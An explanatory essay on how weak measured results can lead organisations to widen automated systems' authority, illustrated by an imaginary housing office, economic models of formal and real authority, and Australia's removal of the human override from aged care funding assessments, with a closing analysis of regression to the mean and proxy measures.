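# When weak results give automated systems more authority

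## How weak results can widen an automated system's authority

An automated system is software that makes or carries out decisions, from a fixed scoring rule to an AI agent that plans and acts over many steps. Organisations that use such systems usually measure the results. When the results are poor, they often give the software less authority, but sometimes they let it decide more. This pattern has no settled name or literature of its own, so most of the terms below come from neighbouring fields.

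Suppose a city housing office uses software to calculate rent support, and caseworkers can change any figure they think is wrong. The office wants no more than 5 per cent of awards to be wrong, but this year's audit finds 9 per cent. Managers notice that caseworkers changed the software's figure in 15 per cent of files. They conclude that the changes are the problem and make the software's figure binding. Nobody has checked whether the wrong awards were the ones caseworkers had changed. The caseworkers may have been catching mistakes, and without them the error rate might have been 14 per cent.

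The audit figure is a *weak result*, meaning a measured outcome below a target, a forecast or a comparison figure. The definition deliberately includes results with any cause, such as bad software, bad staff work, an unlucky year or a target that nobody could have met.

### What the software gains

*Authority* here means what a system may settle or do without a person's agreement. It can grow in four ways. The system may cover more cases, such as disability supplements as well as rent. It may get more power to act, so that it stops payments instead of only recommending that they be stopped. It may get more resources, such as a budget, login credentials or access to tax records. Or people may lose the *override*, the power to replace the system's output in a particular case. The housing office changed only the override, as the Australian government did when it removed the human override from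 aged care assessments.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that letting a system act, rather than only recommend, can change how fast, far-reaching and reversible the consequences are, and that it removes a chance for someone to check first. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it act without user involvement, and it sets out a scale of five user roles, which are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Making the housing system's output binding removes the caseworkers' override and moves them to the observer end of that scale.

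In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) distinguish an AI agent's competence (what it can infer or plan) from its affordances (what its tools let it attempt) and its authority (which effects the surrounding system will permit). They argue that a gain in competence does not by itself justify a gain in authority. The housing office gave its software more authority even though the software had not become more competent.

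Rules about overrides describe authority on paper, and practice can look quite different. Economists have a standard way of putting this. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what gets decided. In their model a superior and a subordinate must choose a project. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, at some cost in time, and the subordinate learns it with probability e. A superior who is informed picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves whatever he proposes, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match. Her expected payoff, with g(E) as the cost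 of informing herself, is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The middle term, (1 − E)e, is the probability that the subordinate's proposal goes through even though the superior has the right to reject it.

A caseworker who uses software to set awards is in the superior's position, and the software is in the subordinate's. If the caseworker has time to work through only one file in ten, and the software always produces a figure, the software settles the other nine awards, whether or not the caseworker can override it. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, so a hiring freeze can widen a system's real authority without any change in the rules. For the same reason, abolishing an override that staff never had time to use changes less than it seems to.

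The analogy with Aghion and Tirole's subordinate is imperfect. The subordinate works harder when his superior cannot overrule him, which is one of the main benefits they find in delegating formal authority, but software does not try harder because its output has become binding. Software also has no career to advance, so any mismatch of interests has to come from somewhere else, such as the company that built it. Park (2026) examines that case in *Behavioural feasible set*. A commercial AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off, and the vendor's training limits which recommendations the system can produce.

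Even people with time to intervene may choose the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. A manager who suspects that human override does little good may therefore be right, but the suspicion should still be checked in the manager's own office.

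### Whose result was weak

What a weak result can justify depends on what produced it. Suppose the housing office was still calculating every award by hand when the audit found the 9 per cent figure. The weak result would then be a measure of how staff performed, and trying software instead would at least make sense as a response. It may still be a mistake, because the audit didn't test how the software would have done.

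In the example, the software and caseworkers together produced the 9 per cent error rate. That figure does not show how either would perform alone, so managers who blame the overrides are guessing.

Finally, suppose caseworkers could never override the software. It calculated every award by itself, 9 per cent were wrong, and the office responds by letting it decide appeals too. This is the most puzzling case because the audit measured only the software, so the errors can't be blamed on caseworkers.

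Economic theory makes the puzzle sharper. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to an organisation that must give the last word either to an AI or to a worker. E is now the probability that the AI identifies the option the organisation likes best, worth B. The worker finds his own favourite with probability e, which rises with his effort, and that option is worth αB to the organisation. With the AI in charge the organisation expects

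EB + (1 − E)eαB,

and with the worker in charge it expects

eαB + (1 − e)EB.

For a given level of effort, e, the two arrangements differ only when both the AI and the worker have found something. The organisation then gets B if the AI decides and αB if the worker does. It may still do better by leaving the worker in charge, because he puts in more effort when the AI cannot overrule him. When the AI has the last word, he is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". In the taxonomy that Athey and colleagues draw from this, people keep the decision rights when the AI is relatively weak and their own aims are close enough to the organisation's.

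The model offers a reasonable case for giving authority to a mediocre system. If E is at least as large as α, the AI should always have the last word, because the workers' aims are so far from the organisation's that even a diligent worker in charge adds nothing. But this case depends on α being low, which is a claim about the staff, and an audit of software that worked alone provides evidence only about E.

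Other facts could justify giving the software more authority. The software may have failed because it lacked tax records that wider access would supply, or it may have missed an unreasonable target while still outperforming every available alternative. Each claim needs separate evidence, because the weak result doesn't establish either one.

If caseworkers pay less attention once the software has the last word, the combined results of caseworkers and software may get worse in the cases the software cannot handle. In the next audit, this would look like another human failure, and an office that reasons as before would take it as another reason to rely on the software. This is an inference from a stylised model, which does not show how often this happens.

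### Expansion, ratchets and their neighbours

*Performance-linked expansion* means giving a system more authority when a weak result is the trigger or the stated reason. The definition includes stated reasons because organisations have other motives, such as saving on salaries, and managers can use an audit to justify an expansion they already wanted.

A *ratchet* is a process in which an organisation widens authority more easily than it withdraws it. A ratchet and performance-linked expansion can each occur without the other, though they are often confused. If the housing office makes the software's figure binding for six months, and the override returns automatically unless the error rate has dropped, the expansion is linked to performance but there is no ratchet. Another office might add a few case types to its software every year because the budget is tight, regardless of results, and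 never remove any, which is a ratchet alone. The worrying combination is an office that treats bad results as a reason to give the software more authority, treats good results as proof that the decision was right, and never treats any result as a reason to reverse it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes the opposite design for AI agents, a "bidirectional authority lifecycle" in which an agent's authority has to stay justified by current evidence and operating conditions.

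*Function creep*, one of several established related terms, usually means the expansion of a system beyond its original purposes. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found the term in hundreds of publications a year but no paper about the concept itself. He defines it more strictly as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". He lists ratchet effects as a related concept, and the two can occur together. But a system's purpose and its authority can also change separately. If the housing office passes its files to the immigration police, the software has a new purpose but may have no more authority over rent awards than before. If the office abolishes the override, the software gains authority while its purpose stays the same.

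*Escalation of commitment* means putting more money or effort into a failing course of action because of what one has already invested in it. An office can escalate its commitment to an automated system while every caseworker keeps the power to override it.

*Earned autonomy* is performance-linked too, with the sign reversed: good results bring more authority. Zhang and Zhang work out a version for AI agents that change after deployment by storing memories or adding tools. The user fixes a ceiling B, here a set of permitted effects, when granting authority. At any later time t the system may propose an active authority, and an outside monitor cuts the proposal down to whatever lies inside the ceiling:

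active authority at t = proposed authority at t ∩ B.

Below the ceiling the user has set, a system's authority may shrink freely but may grow only when specified evidence supports it. Raising the ceiling itself requires a new grant from the user, however good the system's test scores or record. One reason is that the agent that stands to gain from a good record often helps to produce it.

The related idea most easily confused with this one is the *ratchet effect* in economics, because it uses the same word. Under central planning, good results today raise the target for tomorrow. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, gives the classic Soviet example of a factory that met or exceeded its plan and got a higher target in later years, which gave its manager less reason to make an effort now. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current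 performance in setting future targets "almost universal" in economic planning and worked out the enterprise's best response over several periods. Both kinds of ratchet give someone a reason to care about the measured result, but Weitzman's raises the demands on a factory after success, while the kind discussed here increases a system's power and, in its performance-linked form, does so after failure.

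Performance-linked expansion could in principle take two legal forms. A written rule might provide that the override lapses whenever the error rate exceeds 5 per cent for two consecutive quarters. Alternatively, a director might read the audit, decide to remove the override and cite the audit as the reason. Anyone can see in advance when a rule will end the override, but after a discretionary decision an outsider has to work out whether the audit really influenced the director, and the records may not show this.

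The research papers on AI agents reviewed so far contain no written rule that automatically widens a system's authority after weak results. Such a rule may still exist, because it would more likely appear in a statute, a supplier's contract or an agency's internal policy.

### People who see an algorithm err

If organisations behaved like the people in psychology experiments, they would rarely expand a system's authority on the basis of its performance. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants forecast real outcomes, either the success of MBA students or the rank of US states by departing airline passengers. Participants then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. In four of the studies, some participants had first seen how the model's forecasts compared with the true outcomes, some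 had seen how the human's compared, some had seen both and some had seen neither.

Human forecasters produced 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model on the students, and 90 to 97 per cent more on the states. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, while watching the human make larger mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human. This pattern is called *algorithm aversion*. Of the 741 participants who saw both forecasters, 610 saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allow the comparison, even these people chose the model significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform. In the fourth, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

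The effect has limits. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgment. This can be reconciled with the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which participants who had not seen the model's forecasts had more confidence in it than in the human, and seeing the model's errors lowered that confidence.

Something similar seems to hold for AI agents. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 205 participants hypothetical scenarios and found that fewer of them would let an agent share their data automatically when it made mistakes. The follow-up study *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. An organisation that responds to errors by abolishing the override therefore takes away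 the control that makes people more forgiving of those errors.

Many organisations are also wary. In a survey of 240 firms cited in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, many did not use algorithms for forecasting. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of abandoned systems, found that in most cases the organisation that had built or used the system chose to drop it. Because the study looked only at abandoned systems, it cannot show how often a bad result leads to withdrawal or to expansion.

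A housing office may react so differently from a laboratory participant partly because a director who abolishes an override is replacing other people's judgment, not her own. In the last of the five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. They were still averse to the model after seeing it err, but they were readier to bet on it than people had been when the alternative was their own judgment. The researchers warn against relying on this comparison across experiments. The director also sees different evidence. The participants watched the model miss one forecast at a time, with the right answer beside it, while she gets an error rate for the whole office and a count of how often her staff disagreed with the software.

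## Australia's aged care assessments: the removal of the human override

Support at Home is an Australian government programme that pays for care in older people's own homes. It replaced Home Care Packages on 1 November 2025. An assessor interviews each applicant and records the answers in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then converts the answers into one of eight funding levels, which range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level changes a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*.

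Since the programme began, assessors have been unable to change the funding level, even when they think it is clinically wrong. Officials have defended this with figures from the years when assessors had more discretion, arguing that the weak human result justified letting software make the final decision.

### What the assessor enters and what the algorithm settles

An assessment can take up to three hours when someone has complex needs. Officials told a Senate inquiry in 2026 that assessors did about 24 per cent of all assessments by phone. Assessors can type notes into free-text fields to help them write a support plan later, but the algorithm does not use these notes, as The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reported from the hearing. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026) allows non-clinical staff to complete home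 support assessments but reserves comprehensive assessments for clinical staff.

*Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, explains how the algorithm works. The questionnaire contains 11 clinically validated tests, and the assessor uses whichever the case requires. The algorithm first uses the answers to work out what the person can do. It then takes account of how far existing help meets the person's needs. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make someone's care more complicated than that of other people with similar abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out the first two steps but leave out the regression equations used in the third, which give each factor a numerical weight.

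A separate algorithm sets the person's priority for Support at Home, which affects how long they wait for funding.

Assessors still write the support plan. They can also depart from the algorithm's result to recommend residential care, or one of a few short-term services such as end-of-life care. If someone made a mistake in the assessment, the organisation has 42 days to request a correction. But an assessor cannot move a person from, say, level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. The department made no exception for First Nations people, though it told assessors to consider using culturally appropriate tests.

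Formally, a person still makes the decision. The law makes an "assessment delegate" in the assessment organisation responsible for setting the level, but the rules prescribe which level to choose. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the point of such a decision-maker was. Julia Atkinson, a department official, answered that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. She said the assessor's decision is to run the algorithm and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately.

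Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority doesn't quite cover this arrangement. In their model, a superior may reject a proposal, even if she rarely knows enough to do so, whereas the delegate here signs a result that she has no right to reject. Any influence staff still have over the level comes from the answers they enter. An assessor who expects the result to be too low may therefore be tempted to exaggerate a client's difficulties, which would bring discretion back in a less visible form.

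### From trials with an override to a binding result

Development of the tool began in 2020 with prototypes. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small "living lab" trial, in which assessors used the tool on actors playing older people. The assessors could override the result. The department then ran a three-month national trial from April 2023, mainly to collect data for refining the classification system. It covered 22,002 assessments of real people.

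The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were fit for that purpose. Its reviewers found that some tests had produced little data. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants took the tests for incontinence or depression, probably because few people met the criteria for them. Assessors also rarely used the cognition tests during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important these were. Critics have since suggested that the algorithm may underestimate cognitive needs, though nobody has traced such an error to the low use of these tests.

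Taylor Fry mainly assessed whether the data could support a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining funding. The reviewers considered it prudent to run any funding classification this way for a period first. Their review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker, and they urged the department to validate the data further. The department was then planning substantial tests of the model, and it intended to use the results to help decide how much final responsibility a person would keep.

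The Medical Republic dates the decision to remove the override to the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which the government presented in May 2024. The testimony it quotes is a little less definite. Greg Pugh, a senior department official, said that the choice to use an algorithm went through that year's normal budget process, but he said only that government had made the decision about the override. If the date is right, ministers decided before July 2024, when the department planned to start using the classification framework for real applicants.

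Assessment organisations heard about the new limits very late. The department prepared phone calls to them and a new edition of the assessment manual for the eve of the new law. In the talking points for these calls, officials described the change as a clarification, but one of the questions they prepared for begins "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The override button stayed in the software for the permitted cases, and users had to give a reason. The department would monitor its use and raise any misuse with the organisations as part of managing their contracts. Those contracts were worth A$1.5 billion over five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

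The same question also covered how anyone would know that the algorithm gave the correct outcome. The prepared answer was that it rested on data from over 22,000 assessments and that the department would monitor and update it. But those data were used to build the algorithm, so they can't also be an independent test of it. To test it independently, the department would have needed to run the finished version on new people and compare the levels it assigned with the care they turned out to need. The article in Hindustan Times describes such a comparison as the gold standard and says there is no public evidence that anyone has made it. Experts instead estimated how much support a person with given answers would need. The article also says that the government removed the override against expert advice, and that Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, felt "fury" that it was turned into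 a prescriptive algorithm.

### The department's argument and its figures

Pugh argued for the change in his opening statement to the Senate inquiry. He said the old system wasn't working because assessors had so much discretion that people with similar clinical needs received very different support, depending on where they lived and who assessed them, and some received more funding than they needed. As evidence, he said assessors approved about 20 to 25 per cent of packages in 2024–25 at level four, the highest level of the old programme, but the share was as high as 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. He also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds that had built up in Home Care Packages.

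There is a serious argument for removing the override. Money for aged care is limited, and a person who gets a larger package than she needs may be holding funds that someone on the waiting list could use. If two people with the same needs get different packages because they saw different assessors, that is unfair even if neither assessor was careless. A fixed rule removes this unfairness, at least among people whose answers are the same.

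But the 60 per cent figure doesn't show that this was happening. A jurisdiction may approve more high-level packages because its assessors are generous, or because its older residents are frailer or have fewer relatives and residential homes nearby. A jurisdiction with few applicants could also have an unusual share by chance. To separate these explanations, the department would have to compare people with the same needs across regions and assessors, for example by having two assessors see the same applicants independently. The 2023 trial may offer an easier way to do this, since it recorded both the answers and the services that assessors recommended.

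Even if assessors assigned similar people to very different levels, that would not show which assessors were right. The generous ones may have given too much, or the strict ones too little. An algorithm could be perfectly consistent and still serve many applicants badly, for example by putting all of them at level 3.

It is also unclear whether human discretion alone produced the 2024–25 figures. The department had planned to use the new classification framework from July 2024, and it cites more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 as part of the evidence for later changes to the algorithm. If the framework already influenced approvals that year, the figures reflect both the software and the assessors, and it would be a mistake to blame them on human discretion alone.

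The unspent A$4 billion is even weaker evidence. In a radio interview, the minister for aged care, Sam Rae, attributed it to over-allocation, as HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026) reported. But people may also leave money unspent because local providers have no staff, or because they are saving it for when they need more help.

Money has also gone unspent since the algorithm took over. According to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, the MP Rebekha Sharkie told parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. The algorithm had set funding levels for eight months of that year. This time Rae blamed providers' limited capacity, while Sharkie cited an industry body's claim that providers could have served 30,000 more people. The earlier sum had accumulated in people's packages, whereas this one is a single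 year's shortfall against a budget, so the two measure different things. Still, if a lack of providers can leave money unspent now, it could also have done so before the algorithm.

Rae also credited the reforms with cutting waits for an assessment from as much as ten months to consistently under one month. The audit office put the average wait at 53.5 days in October 2025, just before the override ended, with about 113,150 people waiting. A maximum and an average aren't comparable, so the improvement may be smaller than it sounds. It also isn't obvious why removing the override would have shortened the queue, because the assessor still has to carry out the whole interview before the algorithm can produce a result.

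The figures could also be evidence of a budget problem. Assessors who raise a person's level also raise public spending, and a binding algorithm makes that spending easier to predict. The department intended to use the trial data for budget costings as well as for classification. This doesn't prove that saving money was the motive, but budget control would be a reason to remove the override however well assessors judged people's needs.

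### Review requests and the quality of the answers

A person who disagrees with a classification has 28 days to ask the department in writing to review it. By the time of the Senate hearing, the department had registered around 800 requests to review decisions that assessment organisations had made under the new law. It had completed 181 of them and reached a different decision in 24, which is 13 per cent of the completed reviews and 3 per cent of all requests. More than 600 requests were still open.

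Neither percentage measures the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are not a random sample and their requests may not all concern funding levels. The number of people assessed in the same months would be a better denominator, but officials did not give it with the figure of 800. If assessments continued at roughly the 2024–25 pace, only a small fraction of the people assessed asked for a review. The number of people receiving care, about 390,000 in June 2026, is not a suitable denominator because the department moved existing recipients into the new programme without reassessing them.

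The low number of changed decisions is also hard to interpret because, according to the department's talking points, the rules do not allow anyone to approve an ongoing level that differs from the algorithm's. If that applies to reviewers too, they can correct wrong answers in the questionnaire but cannot change a wrong level that the algorithm produced from correct answers. Reviews could then change very few decisions even if the algorithm had serious faults.

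Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that review requests rose nearly sixfold. Some of that rise would probably have happened even with an equally good algorithm, because assessors can no longer settle disagreements on the spot. Officials could not tell the inquiry how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result, so the most direct evidence of disagreement between staff and software is missing.

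The department has responded to reports of bad results by saying that the tool is only as strong as the information assessors enter. This is true, but the tool can also produce a wrong result from correct information, as the MP Monique Ryan replied. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* quotes her as saying that "the algorithmic output can be entirely wrong". The housing office might give an answer like the department's after its next bad audit. People who can no longer change the output still supply the input, so an agency can still blame them for every bad result.

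### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in April 2026. At first it covered complaints about the assessment system but did not directly examine the algorithm, a limit that critics found absurd, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). In a 104-page report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably.

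The department had cited the 2023 trial and the assessments of 2024–25 in its defence. Anderson found that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, as EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reported. This finding bears most directly on the removal of the override, because it means the final algorithm went into use without a live trial, under a law that made its results binding. He also found no meaningful consultation on the current model, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

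Other findings weaken the department's argument about the quality of the answers. The department had not made sure that assessment organisations met the quality-control terms of their contracts, or checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. If the results are only as good as what assessors enter, these were the most important controls.

Anderson also called the tool a "technological black box". Department staff had argued in an internal email in October 2025 that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was not a black box model. Both descriptions are defensible, because the algorithm consists of rules and equations that an expert could follow, but the public had no adequate explanation of how answers became results. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, and Anderson said it was not yet clear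 whether outsiders could use this to reproduce the results. He also found that the department had failed to carry out two recommendations on automated decisions from the royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that miscalculated welfare debts.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong, which limits the support for some of its harsher language. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* paraphrases Anderson as saying that many outcomes were inappropriate. Nobody measured a rate, so that judgment must rest on complaints and other accounts. SocialMag describes one family's complaint that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months, and rightly notes that a single complaint is not a statistical evaluation.

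Anderson made ten recommendations. The central one is to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. He also called for an independent clinical evaluation, a comprehensive review of the legislation on assessments and the rules behind the algorithm, stronger audits and a clearer explanation of people's review rights. The department only "noted" the proposal for an override and pointed to a narrower route for complex cases.

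### The override bill and the review pathway

Parliament had been debating the override well before the report appeared. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, introduced a bill that would let assessors vary the algorithm's result when their clinical judgment indicated it was inaccurate. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would also require assessment notices to explain how the tool was used and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to seek reassessment. The Senate had passed the bill by 2 July 2026, although the governing Labor Party opposed it. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae then promised the government would introduce its own mechanism.

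That promise became an escalation pathway, which lets assessors refer to the department any results they believe are wrong. On 16 October 2026, ten days before the Ombudsman's report, the government announced a strengthened review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priority, due for publication in the first half of 2027.

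The pathway restores less of the override than the bill would. Under the bill, the assessor could correct an applicant's level immediately. The pathway instead sends the case to the department, and how much this helps will depend on how the department defines an exceptional case and how fast it works. Anderson doubted that the pathway would be enough. Even if it opens on time, it will do so fourteen months after the override ended.

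The Senate committee examining Support at Home has also published an interim report with 19 recommendations. One was to change the law immediately so that clinicians could override the algorithms, so Ruston's bill had evidently not restored that power by then. In March, Rae had said the tool was "doing a good job", but in October he and the health minister, Mark Butler, acknowledged that the system "isn't always getting it right".

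### Whether weak results caused the removal

The removal meets the definition of performance-linked expansion because the department cites weak results as a reason for it. Whether those results influenced ministers is much less certain.

The dates raise a problem for the department's account. Ministers apparently decided before the May 2024 budget, but the figures for level-four approvals come from the financial year that began in July 2024. Ministers may have seen similar figures from earlier years, and the unspent funds may already have been growing, but Pugh's statement gives no earlier figures for either.

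The department also gave different reasons at the time. In October 2025 it told assessment organisations that the limits rested on legal guidance and would make outcomes consistent and equitable. Its talking points mention neither the level-four approvals nor the A$4 billion. Officials cited those figures when defending the policy after complaints had begun. Both explanations included consistency, so a belief that assessors were inconsistent probably played some part.

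The law may explain part of what happened, because once the rules prescribed the criteria for each funding level, a delegate had no legal basis for choosing a different level. It isn't clear that the department foresaw this. According to Orange City Life, Anderson found that officials had misunderstood important parts of the law they had drawn up, and might still misunderstand them. Emails from October 2025 that the department released show staff still working out guidance for reviews less than two weeks before the law took effect, but the department withheld much of the internal discussion and legal advice. The advice ministers received before the May 2024 budget would be better evidence of their reasons than officials' later statements.

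## What a weak result shows, and about whom

The managers of the imaginary housing office and the Australian department both used a weak result to justify removing the human override. Written out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. The result is really weak, meaning that the process is doing worse than it should.
2. The people who share in the decisions caused the weakness.
3. The system would do better with more authority.
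4. The organisation can withdraw that authority if the system does not do better.

An audit mostly provides evidence for the first premise, though it may also provide some for the second if it records who made each error. The third is a forecast that doesn't follow from the first two, because even if people cause many errors, the software could cause more without them. The fourth matters because the forecast may be wrong.

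### When a bad year is only bad luck

Suppose twenty housing offices all have a true error rate of 10 per cent, and auditors check 200 cases in each. The audited rates will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. The worst of the twenty will typically be nearly two standard deviations above the average, at about 14 per cent. Managers then make the software's figure binding in that office. Even if this has no effect on errors, next year's audit will probably find an error rate of about 10 per cent there, so the change will seem to have cut errors by about 4 points.

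This is *regression to the mean*. When someone picks a case because its measured result was extreme, the next measurement tends to be closer to the average. The best office's measured error rate will likewise go from about 6 per cent this year to about 10 per cent next year. If that office kept its override, an evaluator who compares the two offices will see errors fall by 4 points where the software took over and rise by 4 points where people stayed in charge. The software will appear to have an 8-point advantage even though the change had no effect.

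It therefore matters how an office came to the managers' attention. If they had chosen one office before the audit, it would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of showing 14 per cent or more. But the chance that at least one of the twenty would do so is nearly 60 per cent. Bigger samples help a lot, because with 2,000 cases from each office, the worst would typically show only about 11 per cent.

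British authorities installed speed cameras, an automated system, partly because of bad results. *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) reviews a national evaluation of more than 4,000 sites. To qualify for a camera, a site needed a certain number of recent collisions, and the years that counted often overlapped with the years that evaluators later used as their baseline. Two researchers estimated how much of the later improvement at 216 urban sites was regression to the mean. At sites with mobile cameras, fatal or serious collisions fell by 51.6 per cent after allowing for the general trend, but by only 17.6 per cent after also allowing for regression to the mean. At sites with fixed cameras, the estimate dropped from 38.9 to 23.5 per cent.

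Allsop thinks these corrections were probably too large. The researchers estimated how unlucky each site had been by comparing it with ordinary urban roads in six counties. But engineers and police had chosen the camera sites partly for their history of speed-related collisions, so the normal collision rate there was probably higher. The 216 sites were also unrepresentative. Allsop still concluded that the cameras had saved around 1,000 people from death or serious injury in the year to March 2004. Regression to the mean can make a real benefit look much bigger than it is, so finding it in the data does not show that the intervention failed.

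American hospitals provide another example, though it doesn't involve automation. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, cuts payments to hospitals when too many of their patients return within 30 days. *Regression to the Mean in the Medicare Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Joshi, Nuckols and colleagues, 2019) found that regression to the mean explained most of the later improvement at hospitals that started with high readmission rates (74.3 to 86.5 per cent, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's summary). Hospitals that started with better than average rates got worse, and regression explained 83.6 to 91.8 per cent of that change. Another study, *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, found that the link between larger incentives and improvement became much weaker after a similar correction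 but did not disappear.

Chance also affects which hospitals Medicare penalises in the first place. In *Luck of the draw*, Wilcock, Joshi and colleagues (2021) simulated 1,000 versions of the same penalty year for 3,130 hospitals, randomly varying which patients each hospital admitted and which of them returned. A hospital's penalty could differ considerably between versions. Luck mattered less for hospitals with more beds, as expected from the effect of sample size in the housing example.

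Allsop describes evaluators' standard correction, the *Empirical Bayes* method, which estimates a site's true rate as a weighted average of its own record and the average for similar sites. Suppose the twenty offices really do differ, with true error rates that have a standard deviation of 2 points around the average of 10 per cent. Chance in the audit adds slightly more variation than that, so an office's own record gets slightly less than half the weight. If an office's audited error rate is 14 per cent, the best estimate of its true rate is about 12 per cent. The office is probably worse than average, but managers should expect about half of its excess to disappear even if they do nothing.

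A simpler remedy is to leave the bad years that prompted the decision out of the baseline. Understanding Uncertainty's *Speed cameras, regression-to-the-mean, and the Daily Mail (again)* describes another report by Allsop, which left out the three years before each camera's installation and estimated a 27 per cent fall in fatal or serious collisions. Official bodies sometimes take neither precaution. Transport Scotland published annual before-and-after comparisons for more than 400 camera sites without allowing for regression to the mean or the general trend, and later acknowledged that these comparisons did not give a reliable estimate of the cameras' effect.

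### When the measure misses part of the work

A result can also be weak every year without the process being bad. Organisations often rely on a *proxy measure*, something they can count that stands in for what they care about. Suppose managers judge a housing office by the share of awards it decides within ten days. Its caseworkers phone applicants about missing payslips, which makes them miss the deadline more often but prevents wrong awards. Software that never phones anyone would do better on this measure while making more mistakes. A larger sample would not help, because the measure doesn't count wrong awards.

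Official error rates can have a milder version of this problem. SNAP is the American programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. USDA (2026), the federal agriculture department, put its payment error rate at 10.62 per cent for fiscal year 2025, against a threshold of 6 per cent. The rate includes underpayments as well as overpayments, and USDA (2025) had said a year earlier that it does not measure fraud. APHSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 SNAP Payment Error Rates*, a statement from an association of state agencies, describes the rates as "complex, sensitive measures" that can fluctuate significantly. The agencies have an interest in saying so, but Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state* also notes that greater complexity tends to produce more errors. A state with more complicated cases could therefore have a higher rate than its neighbour even if its staff were just as careful. This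 makes the rate much weaker evidence of how good a state's staff are than of how accurately the state pays benefits.

People more often worry that proxies make systems look too good. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) describes a hypothetical platform whose AI learns to promote polarising content because its makers judge it by user engagement. By the same reasoning, a platform that stopped promoting such content might seem to be getting worse. Gasser and colleagues recommend several measures that limit one another instead of a single score. In the housing office, an accuracy figure beside the ten-day figure would show what the phone calls achieve.

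### Errors people make and errors they fail to catch

Now suppose the result really is weak. An office's software gets 20 per cent of awards wrong. Reviewers check every award, correct half of the software's errors and wrongly change 2 per cent of the awards it got right. The office wants an error rate of no more than 8 per cent.

Out of 1,000 awards, the software gets 200 wrong, and the reviewers correct 100 of these. They also wrongly change 16 of the 800 correct awards. That leaves 116 wrong awards, a joint error rate of 11.6 per cent, which misses the target. Removing the reviewers would raise the error rate to 20 per cent. But a manager who checks the wrong awards could easily conclude that the reviewers are the problem, because a reviewer approved or altered every one of them.

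The reviewers contributed to the bad result by introducing 16 errors and missing 100. Removing the reviewers would eliminate only the 16, because the other 100 were there before the review. Without those 16 errors, the office would still have had an error rate of 10 per cent and missed its target.

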